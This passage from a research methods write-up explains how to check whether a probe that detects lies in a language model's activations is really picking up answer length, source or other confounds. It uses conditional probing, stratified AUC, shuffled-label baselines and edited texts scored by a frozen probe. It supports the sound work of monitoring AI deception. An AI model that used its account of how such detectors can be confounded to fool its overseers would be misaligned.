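He and colleagues also compare the source probe's AUC with the AUC possible from knowing only which answers are lies. That knowledge is enough to rank role-play answers above trivia answers with an AUC of 0.5 + 0.6 / 2 = 0.80. If a probe on the corrected activations exceeds 0.80, the activations contain information about source beyond lying. A score below 0.80 doesn't rule this out, since the probe may have become worse at using information about lying and still detect source within each class.

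### Splitting the explained variance

Alongside the corrected result, a researcher can report how much of the variance in a score the target and the covariate explain separately and together. This takes three regressions of the score: one on the target, one on the covariate, and one on both. The variance unique to the target is the amount explained by both minus the amount explained by the covariate alone, and the variance unique to the covariate is the amount explained by both minus the amount explained by the target alone. The rest of the explained variance is shared.

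In the earlier example, deceptiveness correlates with the score at 0.5, length correlates with the score at 0.55, and the two correlate with each other at 0.5. Deceptiveness alone explains 25% of the score's variance, length alone explains 30%, and together they explain 37%. About 7% is unique to deceptiveness, 12% is unique to length, and 18% is shared. This split shows how much of the variance is in question, but it can't show whether the shared part should be attributed to deceptiveness, because all four causal diagrams that fitted these correlations give the same split.

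The split can be misleading when length is a collider. If the score encodes only topic difficulty, and lying and difficulty both make answers longer as before, then 8% of the score's variance appears to be unique to deceptiveness, and the shared part is −8%. A negative shared part means that one variable explains more once the other is in the regression, so the unique part isn't reliable evidence that the score encodes deceptiveness.

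The unique parts also depend on how well the researcher measures each variable. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) predicts brain responses to images from visual features and written descriptions. Longer descriptions predicted the responses better, and the visual features then added less. Similarly, a linear length predictor may miss variation that a more flexible one would explain, which makes the part unique to lying look too large.

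### Conditional probing and comparisons within strata

Conditional probing measures what the activations add to a covariate without subtracting anything from the activations. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) train one probe on the covariate alone and another on the covariate together with the activation, then subtract the first score from the second. They contrast this with the common practice of training a probe on the activation alone and subtracting a baseline's score.

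Suppose one number in the activation marks only the answers that break the pattern in the lie data. It is 1 for trivia lies, −1 for honest role-play answers and 0 for everything else.

| Input to the probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Source | 80% |
| Activation | 60% |
| Source and activation | 100% |

The common comparison gives the activation a score of 60 − 80 = −20 points, which makes it look worse than useless. Conditional probing gives it +20 points because the activation supplies exactly the information that source lacks.

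Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to part of speech, using each word's context-free vector as the covariate. In the language model ELMo, the usual comparison gave 0.20 bits of usable information at the first contextual layer and 0.16 at the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline came from information that the word vectors already contained. In RoBERTa, a later model, part-of-speech information that the word vectors lacked also lasted into deeper layers than the usual comparison suggested. The trends across layers didn't change for named entities and sentiment.

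Conditional probing measures only what the activation adds to the covariate, so it understates the total signal if lying itself makes answers longer. An activation that encodes only difficulty can also improve a prediction based on length. The probe must also be able to model nonlinear effects of the covariate. If a linear probe receives only the raw token count, the activation may improve the prediction just by encoding a nonlinear function of length.

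Evaluating the probe within strata is simpler. The researcher calculates the AUC separately for role-play and trivia, then averages the two, weighting each by how many pairs of one lie and one honest answer it contains. A probe that detects only source scores 0.5, while one that detects only lying keeps its same-source AUC of 0.98. The researcher should report both AUCs, because an average can hide a failure in one stratum. This check has the same causal limits as matching, and a probe that detects only answer length would still pass unless the strata also separated short answers from long ones.

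Shuffling labels within strata gives a baseline for what the covariates can explain. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) does this for probes that predict a token's meaning category, shuffling labels within groups of tokens that are similar in frequency, length and other simple features. The shuffling keeps the association between labels and these features but breaks any finer link with meaning. The paper also trains a probe on the simple features alone, and others on random sets of tokens with the same mix of features as the real category. It uses 20 shuffles for each category, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and a stricter test would need more shuffles.

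Merzouk and colleagues used a similar control for their probe, which predicts how many tokens a model has left to write. They shuffled the remaining counts within each answer and trained a probe on the shuffled counts. This probe could learn the answer's average count but not the position within the answer, so the original probe's advantage had to come from tracking position.

### Changing the texts

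A researcher can check this most directly by editing the text so that only the covariate changes, then so that only the target changes. Weon and Kang did both with a reward model that scored solutions to 353 programming problems. They took a correct solution, made a buggy version with one small change, and added comments to both. They tested every version to confirm which ones worked.

| Change to the code | Effect on the raw score | Effect on the corrected score |
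|---|---|---|
| Adding comments to correct code | +0.083 | −0.041 |
| Adding comments to buggy code | +0.154 | +0.035 |
| Replacing buggy code with correct code, no comments | +0.158 | +0.160 |
| Replacing buggy code with correct code, with comments | +0.087 | +0.084 |

The correction reduced the effect of comments to a level not significantly different from zero, and hardly changed the effect of correctness. The effect of correctness was almost certain to change little, because comments were equally common in correct and buggy code. This result therefore doesn't show that the correction would be safe in data where comments and correctness were correlated.

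Correcting for length alone made the problem worse, raising the effect of adding comments from 0.08 to 0.62 for correct code and from 0.15 to 0.68 for buggy code. The reward model gave higher scores to explanatory text at the start of a function and lower scores to a bare comment line, so a single slope for length could not fit both. Even the fuller correction was unreliable on new styles of comment. Of the three that Weon and Kang tried, it overcorrected for one, reduced the effect of another and increased the effect of the third.

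Lies are harder to edit than code because no automatic test confirms that the target is unchanged. The researcher has to recheck the labels after each edit and look for side effects such as the unusual filler in Nyoma's experiment. The researcher should also keep the same probe, because if a new one is trained on the edited texts, a change in score could come from either the activations or the probe. Jayabahu recommends reporting a single frozen probe alongside retrained ones. A frozen probe can score poorly even when the information is still present. In Jayabahu's game, probes trained on a secret bit stated in the prompt scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to work the bit out, although retrained probes reached 1.000.

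### A procedure for the lie probe

Suppose the researcher has the 92% probe and wants to know whether it detects lying or length. In one candidate graph, the scenario writers asked for both lies and full paragraphs (lying ← instructions → length). In the other, lying itself makes answers longer (lying → length).

1. Try to find out which graph is right. The researcher can read the writers' instructions, or generate new lies and honest answers with identical instructions about length. If the new lies are still longer, lying probably contributes to length.
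2. Measure how well length and source predict lying, and calculate the expected loss from each correction.
3. Plant signals with the same correlations and reject any correction that removes much more of them than expected.
4. Report the raw score, the score among answers of similar length from the same source, and what the activation adds to length and source in a conditional probe.
5. Pad honest answers and shorten lies, check that the labels still hold, and score the new texts with the frozen probe.

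If the instructions caused both the lying and the change in answer length, the researcher should correct for length, preferably with a slope fitted while holding lying fixed or with new data in which lying and length are unrelated. A slope fitted to honest and lying answers together gives a harsher test. A probe that passes this test uses more than a linear trace of length, but a lower score may only reflect the correlation between lying and length. If lying itself makes answers longer, the raw score includes a real consequence of lying, and the corrected score estimates only the direct effect.

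| Result | If instructions caused both | If lying makes answers longer |
|---|---|---|
| Lies score higher than honest answers of equal length | The probe detects something beyond length, possibly another effect of the instructions | The probe detects something beyond length, unless a hidden variable such as difficulty affects both length and the score |
| Lies and honest answers of equal length score the same | The original result came from length | The probe detects lies only through their length |
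| Padding an honest answer raises its score | The raw score overstates how well the probe detects lying | The raw score may be useful for detection, but only where lies are longer |

If the researcher can't determine which graph is right, the report should include both readings. When the readings lead to different conclusions, the rewritten texts in step 5 are better evidence than any correction of the original data.
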